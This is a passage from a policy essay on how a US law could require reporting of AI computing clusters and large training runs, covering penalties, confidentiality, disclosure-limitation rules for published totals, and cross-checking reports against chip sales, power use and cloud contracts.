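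A daily penalty also accumulates while a company argues in good faith. For example, a cluster owner might believe it should count 16-bit operations when the agency wants 8-bit ones. Congress could pause the penalty if the company raised the question before the deadline, and let it run if the company stayed silent. King & Spalding point out that Warner's penalties would cover negligent errors in forecasts of a new site's first year, which could encourage cautious and uninformative estimates.

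The House bill on environmental effects has the opposite problem. Its penalty depends on a site's size and the length of the delay, but the agency couldn't impose it until a report was six months late. That wait may be tolerable for reports on annual water use, but a developer could finish a training run and release the model before any penalty applied.

### Copies, other agencies and the end date

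The 1962 amendment that followed *St. Regis* protects the copies companies keep of their census forms. A compute law without similar wording would let another agency demand a company's copy of its compute report. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep the passages they removed from public reports for at least five years, but its reporting section does not protect those records from subpoenas.

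If the copy were fully protected, so that nobody could use it in any proceeding, people suing over an AI accident would lose a useful document. The agency that collected the copy might also need it as evidence that the company had lied. Congress could let only that agency use the copy in proceedings, and leave the company's ordinary records open to subpoena.

Limits on sharing data with other agencies also need to be in the statute. In 1991, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that its own promise of confidentiality didn't bind the Justice Department. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to restrict reports on safety incidents and catastrophic risk to staff with a specific need to know, but it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them. If 30 opted in, 30 more offices, each with its own security, would hold descriptions of stolen models and failed controls.

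A stricter law would list the agencies that could see a company's report and the purposes for which they could use it. Any other agency would have to send the company a separate form. That would annoy companies, which would have to answer similar questions twice, and it could slow an investigation into smuggled chips if the export-control office wasn't on the list.

Leaving out a termination date would prevent the kind of lapse that ended the chemical security program. Congress would lose a regular occasion to drop useless questions, though the data collection would usually still need renewed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every three years. The FRONTIER Act also requires a review of its thresholds every two years, which is a less disruptive way to keep a law current than letting it expire.

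### Declaring at one size and inspecting at another

Chemical plants declare their production above one threshold and accept routine inspections above a higher one. Congress could apply the same system to cluster owners. It might require a short declaration above 5 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 50,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and allow inspections above 10^20, or about 100,000 of those chips.

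The lower threshold would help officials find companies that wrongly claim to be below the higher one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers work out for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations. A developer that concludes it is below that level wouldn't register or hire an auditor, so nobody would routinely check its calculation. With two thresholds, an owner that declared 95,000 chips would be on file, and an inspector could compare that number with other records.

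Inspections would require staff who could tell one chip from another and understand how the machines were connected. Companies would also have to trust the inspectors, because a visit would expose the layout of a valuable site. But there would be few clusters of this size, so a small team could visit them regularly.

### Candor or enforcement

The hardest choice is whether to use the data for statistics or for regulation. Promising to use it only for statistics encourages companies to be candid, but also prevents officials from acting on their answers.

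Suppose a developer reports in January that it will start its largest training run in March and hasn't finished securing the model's weights. Under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge, statisticians could add the run to a national total, but they couldn't warn the officials responsible for AI security. If the report went directly to those officials, they could call the developer the same day. But the developer's lawyers might anticipate that call and make the report less candid, for example by describing the security work as "on schedule."

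An outsider may be able to check a company's chip count, so officials rely less on the company's honesty for that number than for estimates such as its expected growth or the share of its cluster used for training.

Congress could therefore require two reports. A regulator would receive the owner's name, the cluster's location, the number of chips and any training run above the threshold. A statistical agency would receive the estimates under a pledge of confidentiality and publish only totals. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), since replaced by a newer toolkit, describes standard methods agencies already have for protecting individual companies' data when they publish totals. The committee also notes that confidentiality rules can apply between units of the same agency, so one department could run both collections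 if the law kept them separate.

Companies would have to fill in two forms, and the answers might not match. Planned training runs and weak security also don't fit well into either report, because regulators need to know about them early and can't easily verify them. For such questions, a law could punish lies but excuse honest mistakes. The FRONTIER Act does this for its public reports on new models. It forbids knowingly inaccurate statements but exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

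### Why totals can reveal a company's answer

Even if an agency collected compute data only for statistics, it would have trouble keeping each company's data confidential in an industry with a few very large operators. Suppose four companies own all the large clusters in a region, with capacities of 60, 35, 3 and 2, and the agency wants to publish only the total of 100.

The second-largest company can subtract its own 35 from the total of 100, which leaves 65 for the other three. If it guesses that the largest company has all 65, it overestimates its main rival's true capacity of 60 by only 5, or 8.3 percent.

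Statisticians use the p-percent rule to catch this. They choose a percentage, p, and withhold a total if what remains after removing the two largest companies is less than p percent of the largest. With p at 10, the calculation is:

Remainder: 100 − 60 − 35 = 5

10 percent of the largest: 0.10 × 60 = 6

Since 5 is less than 6, the agency withholds the total. Suppose instead that the capacities are 40, 30, 20 and 10. The total is again 100, but the remainder is 30, far more than 4, which is 10 percent of 40. If the second company subtracted its own capacity from the total, it would estimate the largest company's capacity at 70, which is 75 percent too high, so the agency can publish the total.

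The rule tests the second-largest company because it usually has the best information for estimating the largest company's figure. *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions* (O'Malley and Ernst, 2007) explains that if the largest company's figure is safe from that estimate, every company's figure is safe from estimates by any of the others.

The p-percent rule is a special case of the pq-rule, which also accounts for what rivals already know. The value q is how closely the second-largest company can estimate the combined capacity of the smaller ones. The agency withholds the total if that combined capacity is less than p/q times the largest company's figure. Setting q to 100 gives the p-percent rule, which assumes that rivals know very little.

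That assumption may be too generous for AI, since developers often announce their clusters. If the second-largest company in the 40, 30, 20 and 10 example knew the smaller companies' capacity to within 12 percent, its estimate of their combined 30 would be off by at most 3.6, and it could estimate the largest company's 40 to within 9 percent. With p still at 10, the agency would have to withhold this total as well.

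O'Malley and Ernst also note that agencies often add up all of a company's sites before applying the test. A region with 12 data centers but two owners therefore counts as having two respondents. They add that sampling can protect companies, because outsiders don't know how much each answer counts toward the total. A law that covered every large cluster would lack this protection because it wouldn't use a sample.

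Withholding one number is rarely enough to hide it. If the agency published the national total and every region but one, anyone could find the missing region by subtraction. The Census of Agriculture withholds totals that come from fewer than three farms, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes how it also withholds additional figures to prevent this kind of subtraction. The country has enough farms that plenty of useful tables remain. With only a handful of cluster owners, the agency might be left with one national figure, and even that could come from too few owners to publish.

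### Checking a report against other records

Outsiders can't check a chip count as easily as a broadband map. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute rules it examines includes an independent technical way to check reported figures. Officials would have to compare each report with records that other companies keep for their own reasons.

Chip sales are the most direct comparison for a company's declared chip count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Sastry and others for chip producers and sellers to report their transfers. If sellers reported delivering 60,000 chips to a company that declared only 45,000, officials could ask about the other 15,000. The company might have stored them, installed them at a smaller site or resold them, so the law would need to require reports of resales too.

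Congress is considering a related measure, the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026 and senators added a version to their annual defense bill. Tracking exported chips could help show where some of a manufacturer's chips went, but it wouldn't show which American companies had the rest.

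Utility records are easier to get but less precise. Suppose a site's computing equipment draws an average of 40 megawatts and its owner declares 5,000 AI chips. At 1.6 kilowatts each, those chips would use only 8 megawatts. Ordinary servers might explain the difference, but it would be large enough to justify asking the owner about it. If the owner had 25,000 chips and declared 20,000, the discrepancy would probably go unnoticed.

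Contracts can block this kind of check if a utility or landlord has promised secrecy. Warner's bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that restrict the disclosures it requires. King & Spalding notes that this could affect utilities and landlords. A compute law could copy that provision and still keep the information from the public.

Cloud contracts could reveal training by companies that own no machines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals for cloud providers to report how much compute each developer uses and to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring providers to log access under a verified identity and to give only approved users enough compute to train the most advanced models. Restricting compute to approved users would be a licensing system, which a reporting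 law doesn't need.

A contract shows the most computing a customer could have done. Twenty thousand chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 150 days. If a developer rented 10,000 of these chips from each of two providers, neither contract alone would reach the threshold. Officials would have to combine the two providers' reports, so they would need to know who owned the companies that signed the contracts.

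Developers could then report what the contracts leave out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes auditable reports that list each activity separately, including pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), fine-tuning and testing, and show the calculation behind each figure. An auditor could compare the total with the cloud bill and ask the developer to explain any unused time.

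*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for ways to verify which chips belonged to a cluster during a training run, because a developer could otherwise report only some of them. Such verification would provide better evidence than an invoice, but regulators would need chips and software that support it. A new law could begin with sales records and contracts, which already exist.

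### Objections to reporting compute

Developers can estimate compute before training, so it is a reasonable trigger for a report, though a much weaker basis for deciding whether a model is safe. Critics object that compute is a poor measure of risk. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. Warner's separate bill on model testing avoids a compute threshold and covers models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks.

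Counting the right compute is also getting harder, because developers can improve models by using more compute after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers rules that would count all the compute used to develop and run a model. Such rules would be more intrusive, since officials would have to learn what the machines were doing as well as whether a large training run was happening. The paper still expects some broader form of compute governance to be necessary, because using a lot of compute is a fairly reliable way to make models more capable.

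Thresholds go out of date in two ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years, training compute would grow 64-fold, and a threshold that once caught only the largest run in the world would catch many routine ones. More efficient methods would let capable models escape reporting. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 7.5 × 10^25 after two years, and its developer wouldn't have to report it.

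An agency that could raise or lower the threshold could deal with either problem. It could also use two tests, such as a fixed number of operations and a place among the year's ten largest training runs, though developers wouldn't know their rank until others had reported.

Developers might also split their training to stay below a threshold. The FRONTIER Act addresses the simplest version of this by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original run. It seems to leave out distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a larger one, because the definition doesn't clearly count the larger model's operations. The same wording could also cover too many companies. A startup that slightly modified a freely available model could arguably become a frontier developer if someone else had trained that model with more than 10^26 operations.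 Requiring a minimum amount of added compute would fix this.

The risk of leaks, already a worry with the 2024 proposal, is a harder objection to answer. The agency could limit the damage by not collecting everything. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require auditors to read sensitive records on the premises, and lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. Officials could review descriptions of a developer's defenses in the same way and keep only a record of their conclusions. They would still have to hold the basic list of owners and locations, but anyone can already find many large data centers because of their size.

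The burden should be modest if the threshold is high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. A threshold based on electricity use would cover more respondents, since EIA's proposed survey of sites above 1 megawatt would have 1,400. If officials wanted to check the figures, chip sellers, utilities and cloud providers would also have to report, so the total burden would exceed the hours that cluster owners and developers spent on their own forms.

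The government would also need money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions and authorizes no appropriation or special hiring power. An earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the office pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. The current bill lets the office charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so the fees wouldn't pay for engineers to check the developers' reports.
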